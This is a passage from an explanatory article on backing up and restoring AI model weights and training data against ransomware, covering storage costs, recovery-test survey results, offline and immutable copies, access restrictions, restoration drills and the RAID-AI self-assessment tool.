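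The price of storage is unlikely to explain missing backups at a company like the boiler firm. Its finished model takes up 16 gigabytes. A checkpoint from which training can resume also contains the optimiser's records of recent changes to each weight, and in a common setup takes up about 14 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes. Storing fifty of these, 5.6 terabytes in all, would cost $112 a month at 2 cents per gigabyte. More likely, nobody is responsible for the copies, because the engineers assume that the company's normal backups include the training server and the administrators don't know what is on it.

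A backup may also fail when the company needs it. ITWeb's *Data trust and AI readiness survey* (2026), conducted with Veeam, polled 140 senior technology leaders in Africa. Of these, 52% were very or extremely confident of recovering clean data after a ransomware attack, but 32% had never done a full recovery test, hadn't done one in over a year or didn't know when the last one was. Among organisations that had completed a test, 45% reported only partial success, significant gaps or failure.

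Keepit's *New Survey Highlights Gap Between Perceived AI Readiness and Tested Disaster Recovery* reports that 94% of 301 technology decision-makers were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents. It also reports that 52% had doubts about this, which is hard to reconcile with the 94%. Only 32% tested their plans monthly. Keepit and Veeam both sell backup services, so they benefit if customers worry about recovery. Neither survey measured whether anyone could restore a model's weights.

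### Protecting a model from encryption

The simplest defence is an offline copy, such as a drive kept unplugged, which ransomware can't encrypt. Another option is immutable storage, where nobody can change or delete a file until a set date. Both kinds of copy should go back several versions, because an intruder may have altered the latest one before anyone noticed the break-in.

The magazine Entrepreneur recommends setting up automatic backups after events such as a training run or the arrival of new data. This suits models better than a fixed schedule, because a model can stay the same for months and then change completely in an afternoon. It also warns that companies often save the data but forget the details of the model version and its software environment. Those details would also make a rebuild cheaper than the original development.

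Keeping the training data and the weights in separate places, with different passwords, makes it less likely that one intruder will destroy both. Clark says companies commonly keep them on the same machine, though he gives no figure. In the illustrative table, a surviving copy of either lowers the limit.

Restricting access limits what an intruder can encrypt. The boiler company's serving software has to read the weights but never change them, so its account should not have permission to write to them. This would stop an intruder who controlled only that account. It might not stop one who took over the whole machine, as JADEPUFFER tried to do, unless a separate storage system enforced the restriction. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 80% of organisations using SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running models, do not even change five insecure default settings, including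 direct exposure to the internet.

A restoration drill should end with a working assistant, because the recovered files may lack something the model needs. The boiler company could load its backup on a clean computer, compare the file's fingerprint with one it had saved earlier and ask 50 questions whose answers it already knew. Diana Kelley told SC Media that companies should be ready to recover their models, training and test data, vector stores and records of where each model came from.

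A company that doesn't know where to start can use RAID-AI, a free self-assessment that Behnaz Karimi and Yuvaraj Govindarajulu developed over two years. Poireault reported its release on 30 October 2026. The assessment covers ransomware attacks on AI systems, whether or not the attacker uses AI. Security teams use it to rate their own protections from zero to five. Some of these protections are general, such as recovery and staff training, and others concern AI data, tools and running systems.

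RAID-AI relates the answers to existing security guidelines from NIST and CISA and reports the weakest areas. Users don't have to connect their systems or upload documents, so the tool is easy to try, but nobody checks the answers as an audit would. Karimi recommends that managers, engineers and AI security specialists complete it together, which could expose wrong assumptions about who is making the backups. The confidence of the African technology leaders is still a reason for caution, because a high score for recovery means little unless the team has recently restored a model.
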